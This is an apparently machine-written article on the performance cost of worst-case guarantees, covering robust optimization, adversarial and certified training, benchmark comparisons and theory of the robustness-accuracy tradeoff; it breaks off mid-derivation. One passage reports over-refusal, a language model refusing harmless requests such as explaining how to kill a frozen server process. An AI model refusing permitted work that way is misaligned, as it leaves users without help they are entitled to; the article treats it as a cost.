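# The performance cost of worst-case guarantees in training aligned models

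## Worst-case guarantees and the ways they cost performance

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets them so that the function gives good answers, usually meaning good on average, on a collection of examples. Developers then measure the model's accuracy on a different set of examples and accept that a small share of its answers will be wrong. A worst-case guarantee is instead an assurance that the model will behave acceptably in every case of a stated set, including cases that almost never come up in ordinary use.

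A model can perform well on average and still fail badly in the worst case. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) describe an image classifier that recognises a photograph of a sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, too small for a person to notice, the classifier labels the photograph a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. Such images hardly ever arise by chance, so a test on ordinary photographs would not reveal the problem.

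Guarantees against failures like this one usually have drawbacks. A model that has to withstand every invisible alteration may read unaltered photographs less accurately or take longer to train, and a chatbot with a similar guarantee may refuse harmless requests. The size of these drawbacks, and how many of them are avoidable, matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend.

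### Two objectives

Ordinary training minimises the expected loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(\theta,x,y)\,\big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an input such as an image, and y is the correct answer. D is the distribution of inputs and their correct answers, and E is the average over that distribution. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The goal of training is to find the θ that makes the average loss smallest.

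Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put one extra operation inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\,\Big]$$

Here δ is an alteration added to the input, and S is the set of alterations the model must withstand. For each input, the inner maximum is the largest loss that any alteration in S can cause for the current model. Training minimises the average of these largest losses.

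S is an example of an uncertainty set, the set of cases a guarantee covers. The term comes from robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics for finding decisions that stay acceptable when the data differ from the estimates. The more common term in machine learning papers is "perturbation set". For images, the set usually contains every alteration that changes no pixel by more than a fixed amount ε, called the radius of the set. Instead of inputs, an uncertainty set can contain possible values of uncertain data, probability distributions, or reward functions, which are the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour.

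The set S of permitted alterations normally includes leaving the input unchanged. The largest loss over S is then at least as large as the ordinary loss, so a model with a low worst-case loss also has a low ordinary loss. However, the parameters θ that minimise the worst-case loss may not minimise the ordinary loss, so a model trained for the worst case can perform worse on unaltered inputs than one trained on the ordinary loss.

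The worst-case objective still averages over inputs, so a model can score well on it while failing completely on a few photographs. Classical robust optimization is stricter. The survey *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) gives a general form in which a decision must satisfy its constraints for every value in the uncertainty set.

In both fields, the guarantee applies only inside the set. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, list among the method's basic assumptions that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences when, and only when, the actual data lie inside the set. Calling a model "robust" therefore means very little unless the set is named. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) points out that a decision that performs well against one set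 can even do worse against another than a decision made without considering robustness.

### Tested, probably proved, proved

It is hard to check whether a classifier withstands every alteration in S. For an image, S contains too many alterations to try them all, so researchers instead offer assurances of varying strength.

The weakest is a test against known attacks. An attack is an algorithm that searches for a damaging alteration, typically by using the gradient to increase the loss and returning the alteration to S whenever it falls outside. If the attack succeeds, the model has failed on that input. If it finds nothing, a better attack might still succeed, and Kohli and colleagues warn that testing against a weak attacker gives a false sense of security.

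A stronger assurance is a proof that holds with high probability. The main example is randomized smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) develops. The method builds a new classifier from an existing one by adding random noise to many copies of the input, having the existing classifier label each copy, and returning the most common label. A theorem converts the size of the majority into a radius within which the label cannot change. The procedure can only estimate the majority by sampling, and the estimate may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore restates the guarantee as follows: with probability at least 1 − α over the procedure's own randomness, any label and radius it returns are correct. With α at 0.001, the procedure issues a false certificate in at most one run in a thousand. This error rate does not depend on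 how likely an attack is or how skilled the attacker is. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

The strongest assurance is a proof. A program called a verifier takes the network, one input and the set S, and calculates the smallest lead the correct answer can have over its closest alternative anywhere in S. If that lead is above zero, no permitted alteration can change the answer. Calculating it exactly is an NP-complete problem, so the time needed can grow extremely fast as networks get larger. Many verifiers therefore compute an estimate that may be too low but never too high. A positive estimate still proves that the answer cannot change, but a negative one is inconclusive, because the network may be vulnerable or the estimate may just be too low.

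Attacks and verifiers thus close in on the truth from opposite sides. Attacks make a model look more robust than it is, and verification makes it look less so, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) observe in *SoK*, their survey of certified robustness. The same holds for the loss in the worst-case objective:

$$\text{loss under the attack} \;\le\; \text{true worst-case loss} \;\le\; \text{computed upper bound}$$

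Adversarial training minimises the quantity on the left, and certified training the one on the right.

Papers in this field report up to three kinds of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack, usually AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the model's answer is correct throughout the uncertainty set.

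| Test images | Unaltered | After the attack | Proof for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | correct | correct | yes |
| 5–6 | correct | correct | no |
| 7–9 | correct | wrong | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | no |
| Accuracy | clean: 90% | robust: 60% | certified: 40% |

The attack failed to break images 5 and 6, and the verifier failed to prove them safe. A stronger attack might break them, or they may be safe and the verifier ran out of time or precision. The share of images that withstand every alteration in the set is therefore between 40% and 60%. Robust accuracy can never fall below certified accuracy, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, because no attack inside the set can break an image that has been proven safe. But a low certified accuracy may reflect either a fragile network or one that is hard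 to analyse. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe adversarially trained networks as far harder to attack than ordinary ones, but without any certificate and possibly open to stronger attacks.

### The price of robustness in a small example

Suppose a delivery firm wants software to choose one route for its trucks to use every day. The route over the bridge is quick. The route through the city centre is even quicker on clear roads but poor in heavy traffic, and the ring road is slow but consistent. The firm expects clear roads on 50% of days, heavy traffic on 49%, and a bridge closure after the truck has left on 1%. When the bridge closes, a truck heading for it has to turn round, and the diverted cars clog the centre. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

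| Route | Clear roads (50%) | Heavy traffic (49%) | Bridge closes (1%) | Average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 90 | 80 | 10 | 84.3 | 10 |
| City centre | 96 | 50 | 30 | 72.8 | 30 |
| Ring road | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60.0 | 60 |

If the firm trusts its estimates and wants the best average, it takes the bridge, the nominal solution, which is the best choice when the data are exactly as estimated. If it instead wants the best worst case over all three scenarios, it takes the ring road, which never scores below 60. The price of robustness is the nominal performance lost by requiring the guarantee, here 84.3 − 60.0 = 24.3 points.

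Now suppose the bridge operator starts announcing every closure a day ahead, so that no truck can run into one, and the firm removes that scenario from the uncertainty set. Over the two remaining scenarios, the worst scores are 80 for the bridge, 50 for the centre and 60 for the ring road. The bridge now has both the best average and the best worst case, so the price of robustness is zero, even though the routes and the software haven't changed. The entire earlier price came from the closure scenario, which accounted for 1% of days.

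Under the worst-case criterion, a scenario's probability doesn't matter once the scenario is in the set. If the other days were split evenly between clear and busy, a firm that averages over scenarios would switch to the ring road only if the bridge closed on more than one day in three. The worst-case firm switches even if the bridge closes on one day in a million. Ignoring probabilities is useful when they are guesswork or when an adversary picks the scenario, but it sacrifices performance needlessly when the scenario cannot happen.

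A large performance loss can be justified. Suppose surprise closures do happen, and the firm's contracts require a score of at least 30 every day. The city-centre route meets that requirement with an average of 72.8, so the protection the firm needs lowers its average score by 11.5 points. Choosing the ring road would lower it by another 12.8 points for protection that no contract requires. This second loss is called conservatism, the performance given up beyond what the needed protection requires. Telling the two losses apart takes a judgement about what can happen and how bad it would be, which no optimisation procedure can supply. When a solution turns out to be too conservative, Gorissen and colleagues advise revising the uncertainty set or delaying some decisions until more of the data are known.

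### What developers pay with

In image classification, training for worst-case guarantees mostly lowers clean accuracy. The second-largest effect is extra compute. An attack that takes ten steps needs roughly ten extra passes through the network for each parameter update, and verification after training requires more compute still.

Training a language model to meet a worst-case guarantee can also cause over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model trained never to help with a dangerous request may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen process on a server. A benchmark of exam questions will not detect over-refusal, since exam questions seldom sound dangerous.

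Worst-case guarantees can also delay deployment. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, separates lost performance, development effort and time to deployment, and counts the refusal of legitimate requests as lost performance. He also suggests measuring some of these taxes as extra computation. A model that has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart needs twice the computation per question, which is a tax of 100%.

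The alignment tax is the performance lost, and the extra compute, money or time spent, by choosing an aligned system over an unaligned one. Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes, no tax, which leaves no reason to deploy the unaligned system, and the loss of all performance. The price of robustness is part of this tax only if alignment requires a worst-case guarantee. Researchers disagree about whether it does and about how large the tax is.

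The case for giving up some performance for a worst-case guarantee rests on rare, severe failures, which averages handle poorly. If a system does something disastrous once in a million requests, a developer who tries 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A service that answers a billion requests a day would encounter the failure about a thousand times daily, and a user who searches for the triggering request doesn't have to rely on chance. Training on average loss also gives such failures little weight, because it counts each one in proportion to its frequency. A loss of 1,000 units that occurs once in a million cases adds only 0.001 to the average, so a remedy that adds 0.01 to the loss in every case makes the average worse. Kohli and colleagues argue that even very small failure probabilities are unacceptable where a single mistake can have large consequences.

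But a guarantee that lowers performance too much can also defeat its purpose. Leike worries that customers who care about a lost capability will move to a competitor's less aligned model that still has it. He suggests that in a competitive market even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive. So a developer who makes the uncertainty set too wide may end up with a well-protected model that few people use.

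## How much accuracy adversarial training costs

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by training it on altered images instead of the originals. Before each parameter update, an attack algorithm alters the images, within the uncertainty set, to raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues established the standard version, and many later versions modify it.

### Projected gradient descent inside the training loop

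The attack in their method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the set around the original image. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would make the model's answer worse. It then moves every value one step in the harmful direction, returns the image to the set if it has left, and repeats:

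$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here x^t is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value moves by the same amount. The projection Π replaces an image outside the set with the nearest image inside it.

For photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. A value of 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing towards a brighter pixel, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign.

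When the attack finishes, the training algorithm updates the parameters as if the altered image were an ordinary example with the same correct label. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, gives a reason to expect this to work, because under certain conditions the gradient at the worst alteration is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't meet some of those conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

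An attack with ten steps multiplies the compute because each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, as an ordinary update does. The steps also have to run one after another, since each begins where the last one ended. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, describe adversarial training as typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Ten steps remain a common choice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), for example, uses them for three training methods.

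Training against an attack that takes less compute can leave a network vulnerable to stronger attacks. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against a one-step attack at the same radius, it classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack but 0.0% under PGD, because it had learned to resist only the one-step attack's predictable perturbations.

Training against PGD itself worked better but lowered clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, a wide network had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training, a loss of 7.9 points. Its accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%. A narrower network lost 13.3 points of clean accuracy, from 92.7% to 79.4%, and was slightly less robust than the wide one. On MNIST, a much easier collection of handwritten digits, the loss was only 0.4 points,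 although the smallest networks gave the same answer for every image after PGD training.

### TRADES and the exchange rate

PGD training has no setting that says how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues added one. They start from the observation that a classifier can fail under attack for two reasons: it already misreads the unaltered image, or it reads the image correctly but the image lies so close to the border between two answers that a permitted alteration carries it across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

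$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\;+\;\beta\,\max_{x'\in x+S} L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The function f_θ(x) gives the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. The left term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The right term measures how far an attack can shift the model's probabilities, whether or not the original answer was correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this shift as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms. When β is zero, the method is ordinary training. Increasing β makes the model's probabilities more stable under attack but reduces accuracy.

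They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with ten values of the weight and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. Five of the results:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. The loss was about a quarter of a point between weights of 0.1 and 1, and about nine tenths of a point between 1 and 5. Any single figure for the accuracy lost to adversarial training therefore depends on the weight chosen, as well as on the task. On MNIST, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point in total.

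### Comparing 186 robust models with ordinary ones

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning, and adds attacks tailored to particular models where they exist. The best-known TRADES model withstood PGD on 56.6% of images in its own paper, but its robust accuracy on RobustBench is 53.1%. The leaderboard also shows that some of the extra computation can be avoided. *Adversarial Training for Free!*, which saves passes by reusing gradients, reached 86.1% clean and 41.5% robust accuracy, compared with 87.1% and 44.0% for PGD training on the same architecture.

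A leaderboard of robust models doesn't show how much accuracy they lost in becoming robust, since that requires a comparison with ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for all 186 models in four RobustBench categories, which differ in their images and uncertainty sets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger photographs. The usual l∞ radius limits the change to each pixel value, while an l2 radius limits the overall change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

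The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between the robust models and five kinds of ordinary baseline.

| Category | Robust models | Best ordinary model | Best up to the same year | Median ordinary model | Same or similar architecture | Exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.9 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
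| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −29.4 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −17.8 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Adversarial training reduces accuracy least in the l2 category, which also has a much smaller uncertainty set. A change spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image can alter each by only about 2.3/255 within an l2 radius of 0.5, whereas the l∞ category allows every value to change by up to 8/255.

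The choice of baseline can double the apparent loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, the average robust model trails the best ordinary model by 17.9 points and an ordinary model of the same architecture by 8.5. A company that could buy any classifier on the market gives up the full 17.9 points, but the 8.5-point gap is closer to the effect of adversarial training itself, because much of the remaining difference comes from better architectures and more training data. Comparing models from the same year hardly changes the result, since the best ordinary models appeared early and kept their lead.

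The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the study has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. The second figure somewhat overstates its robustness, because RobustBench records a tailored attack that lowers it to 73.1%, slightly below the 73.7% of the model it was built from. That earlier model, with 93.7% clean accuracy, is now first in RobustBench's ranking. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) cites an estimate that robustness on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%.

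The leading model trails the best ordinary classifier by 5.8 points, from 99.5%. It trails the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for reference, which scores 94.8%, by only 1.1 points, but that network is smaller and was trained without the leading model's 300 million additional synthetic images. Whether the robust model is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. If all errors are equally serious and every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, the robust model makes fewer errors overall than RobustBench's ordinary network when attackers alter more than about 1.5% of inputs. Against the best ordinary classifier, the threshold is about 7%.

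### How far to trust these averages

About half of the architecture matches, 94 of 184, are approximate. Where nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture, Bunzel substituted a related one. For CIFAR-100, the study seems to have mistakenly used the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a far easier task. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy and is listed as 20.21 points below its matched baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the study's CIFAR-10 figure for the substitute architecture. The closest genuine CIFAR-100 baseline in the study is 80.75%, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The largest matched gap in the category, 34.48 points, fits the same explanation, because RobustBench lists a model of that architecture with 60.86% clean accuracy, which again implies a baseline of 95.34%. The average of 17.5 points is therefore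 probably too high, and the 14.0 points from exact matches is a safer figure, though it comes from only ten models.

Other features of the comparison probably make the cost look too small. Many of the robust models were trained on millions of synthetic images that weren't used to train the matched ordinary models. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from an original training recipe, although improved versions were available. The ordinary CIFAR leaderboards have only 20 to 22 entries, so adding or removing one model can shift the median. Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables, but the tables agree with RobustBench wherever the two overlap.

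The averages also mix models that offer very different levels of protection. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the l∞ category withstand AutoAttack on fewer than 2% of images, so they lost some clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. A small certified network has the lowest clean accuracy on the list, 44.7%.

The effect of adversarial training on accuracy is easier to track over time within one architecture. WideResNet-28-10, a common mid-sized network, reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training. An adversarially trained version from 2019 had 59.2% clean and 28.4% robust accuracy. A version from 2024, which also trained on 50 million synthetic images, had 73.9% and 39.2%. The gap in clean accuracy shrank from 21.5 points to 6.9, while robust accuracy rose by almost 11 points. Across the leaderboard, the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models also rose, from 62.6%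 for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024.

Without the synthetic images, the loss of accuracy is still large. *PRBench* (2025), which compares ordinary and robust models trained under one protocol, reports 79.4% clean accuracy for an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier and 61.1% for a WideResNet-28-10 with PGD training, about 18 points less.

### Work since 2024

VanillaBench includes no models from after 2024 because the leaderboard has none. As of April 2026, neither of RobustBench's l∞ lists for CIFAR contained a newer model. Researchers still use the older models. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses 17 ImageNet classifiers from the February 2025 ranking.

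Some newer work has moved to larger models that combine vision and language. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses adversarial training in both the pre-training of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, and the instruction tuning of LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts images. The paper describes the resulting models as highly robust and still broadly useful. This is encouraging, but broad usefulness is a looser standard than clean accuracy on a fixed test, so the result isn't directly comparable with those in the table above.

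In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 loses some accuracy for almost no gain in robustness. They identified training images that the model classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual radius. Weakening the attack on these borderline images during training raised clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged. Weakening it on the other images made the model much less robust.

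Combining models can also recover accuracy. The leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench has 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a robust network and an accurate one, has 83.1% and 41.8%. It gains almost 8 points of clean accuracy and loses less than 1 point of robust accuracy, but it has to run two networks for every image.

### Losing robustness by gaining accuracy

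Accuracy and robustness can also conflict when a model isn't being trained for robustness. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues used seven ordinary fine-tuning methods to adapt an image model, already trained on 14 million pictures, to new tasks. They repeatedly attacked the model during fine-tuning, at a small radius of 1/255. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, most methods brought clean accuracy to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%.

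Their explanation is that the model first adapts the general features it already has, and later picks up fine details that predict the right answer but that an attacker can easily change. The decline was steeper for tasks that require fine distinctions, such as telling 200 bird species apart, than for CIFAR-10. It also depended on the method. Updating every parameter and updating only the final layer both gave a poor balance on all five datasets. Accuracy on images in a different style, such as sketches instead of photographs, roughly followed ordinary accuracy. A developer who wants a model to cope with unfamiliar images therefore can't assume that resistance to attacks will provide it, or that the two reduce ordinary accuracy by the same amount.

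### When a few points decide whether a robot works

A drop in percentage points may not show how much the lost accuracy matters in use. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models on three robot tasks. In one task, networks steered a simulated car using camera images, and leaving the road counted as a crash. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 drives in the seasons they had trained on. At the larger training radii, no adversarially trained network drove safely. Adversarial training also led to more crashes in autumn and at night, conditions that none of the networks had trained on.

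Another task was to recognise hand gestures that switch a mobile robot on and off. Adversarial training at a radius of 4 lowered the clean accuracy of one network, ResNet50, from 93.5% to 68.6% on a new set of images, and raised its accuracy under attack on the validation images from 2.3% to 77.0%. But earlier trials with the physical robot had suggested that it needs more than 90% validation accuracy to work acceptably, and a robot that misreads almost a third of its commands is of little use even if nobody attacks it.

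Lechner and colleagues conclude that the accuracy lost outweighs the robustness gained. They write in the abstract that it does so "by an order of magnitude", but in the body of the paper that phrase compares the accuracy loss with the few points that newer training methods recovered. The case against adversarial training here is based on the crashes and the 90% threshold, and it would be weaker if attacks on such robots were common.

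### Cases where the cost disappeared

Adversarial training has sometimes improved accuracy on unaltered images. Lechner and colleagues mention earlier work in which mild attacks during training had this effect on vision transformers, a type of image network. That work used the attacks to help the models generalise rather than to give them strong protection.

At least three of the 184 robust models with an architecture match in VanillaBench beat their baseline. Two did so on CIFAR-10 with the l2 radius, by 0.40 and 0.17 points, and one on ImageNet, by 0.39 points. Both CIFAR-10 models were matched only approximately, and every exact match in that category fell at least 0.84 points short of its baseline. The ImageNet match is exact, but a better training recipe for the ordinary model could easily erase such a small lead.

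Clean accuracy rose more on the gesture task. The largest vision transformer in the experiment had 85.9% clean accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and 88.9% after adversarial training at a radius of 8, combined with a technique that also perturbs the network's parameters. Its accuracy under attack rose from 20.8% to 89.7%. The 3-point gain in clean accuracy is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so it may be chance, but there is no sign of a loss. However, a much smaller transformer with ordinary training reached 94.1% on the same test. Adversarial training therefore shows no loss of clean accuracy when the baseline is the same large model with ordinary training, but a loss of about 5 points when the baseline is the best available model.

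## Whether the accuracy loss is unavoidable

The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models could come from the images themselves, in which case no training method will close it, or from the way researchers train and test robust models. The argument that the loss is unavoidable assumes that accurate classifiers rely partly on details an attacker can change, that nothing else in the image predicts the answer as well, and that more training data would not help. It also assumes that an attacked image keeps its original label, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake.

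### A task where the conflict is provable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

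Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean ηy, where y is the correct label (+1 or −1) and η is small. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all d weak features is very reliable. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. The strong feature alone is right with probability p, say 95%.

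Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06. That is far too little to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1. But it moves the centre of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that

$$\text{clean accuracy}\ge 1-\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

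The theorem requires p to be at least 0.5 and below 1, and an attacker who can change each feature by at least 2η. It applies to every classifier, however flexible, even with unlimited data.

The case of p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01 shows why the bound holds. In unaltered data, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones on 5% of inputs, and the weak features are right on those inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can err on at most 1% of all inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. After the attack, the strong and weak features disagree on 95% of inputs, and the strong feature is right. These conflicts are indistinguishable from the original ones, so the classifier still follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%, which matches the formula.

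At 96% clean accuracy, the cap on accuracy under attack rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, so robustness in this example requires giving up only about 5 points of clean accuracy.

Photographs are conjectured to resemble this task, and Tsipras and colleagues found some support for this in linear classifiers that tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the digit, while adversarial training gave no weight to any pixel below a certain correlation.

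### How far apart the classes lie

The theorem depends on the two classes overlapping once the attacker has moved the inputs. To check whether real images are that close together, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the smallest distance between images of different classes in each of four datasets. The distance between two images was the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

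| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair between test and training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for the last two datasets exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every row the distance is more than twice the radius, and Yang and colleagues prove that this is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. An attack moves an image at most one radius away from its own class, which leaves every other class more than one radius away, so the label stays the same.

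The proof requires the classes to be separated across all possible images, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that close pairs must at least be rare. But a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' task would also appear well separated, even though the theorem rules out a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust on that task. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples, the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over 60 times the attack radius. Almost any two examples are far apart in high dimensions, so the distances in the table are weak evidence about the classes.

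Human vision may be better evidence that the loss is avoidable. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* argues that people classify images accurately and aren't affected by alterations they can't see, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. But Tsipras and colleagues argue that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile details that people ignore. If so, a model as robust as people might also be limited to their accuracy.

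Recent theory has made progress on classes that do meet. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, a 2024 paper, argues that uncertainty in the labels themselves limits how much accuracy anyone can certify. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, work out how the limit depends on the radius. Where the correct label alternates over a short stretch of inputs, a classifier can ignore the stretch and get part of it wrong, or follow it and leave the inputs there open to attack. In the worst case some added error therefore remains even for a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. When labels change abruptly and ambiguous inputs are common, this error is of the order

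$$r^{\,\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$$

where r is the radius, β measures how smoothly the label probabilities change, and α measures how rare the ambiguous inputs are. With β = 1 and α = 0.5 the exponent is 0.75, so halving the radius removes only about 40% of the unavoidable error. The paper also identifies radii at which a method that learns unaltered inputs at the best possible rate cannot reach the best rate under attack.

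Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove a more hopeful result. If the classifier can take any shape, the border that the best robust classifier draws between two classes lies within a constant times √ε of the most accurate border, where ε is the attack radius, or within a constant times ε if that border is smooth. They describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers all classifiers, including more flexible ones. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues fix the data and let the radius shrink, while Tsipras and colleagues give the attacker a radius large enough to reverse the weak features. For finite data, the new result may need as many as 1/ε^(3d) examples, where d is the number of input values. With ten input values and a radius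 of 0.1, that is 10³⁰ examples.

Another proof concerns linear transformers, a simplified form of the architecture behind language models. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that, except in special cases, adversarial training lowers their accuracy on clean inputs by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data.

### Too little training data

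Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a training set may be too small to find it. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.5% of new ones. Under attack, it classified about 93% of the training images correctly but only 43.5% of new ones, so much of its robustness did not carry over to images it hadn't seen.

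Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, model each class as a cloud of points around a centre with d coordinates. Each coordinate of the centre is about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate is much larger, of order d^(1/4). A single labelled example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy, because the classifier uses the example as its estimate of the centre, and on an ordinary input the errors in the different coordinates mostly cancel.

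An attacker can make those errors add up instead, by shifting every coordinate by ε in whichever direction the flawed estimate counts against the correct answer. Over d coordinates this is worth about ε·d·d^(1/4), compared with a signal of about d, so in high dimensions the attacker wins. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, and the classifier becomes robust once

$$n\;\gtrsim\;\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

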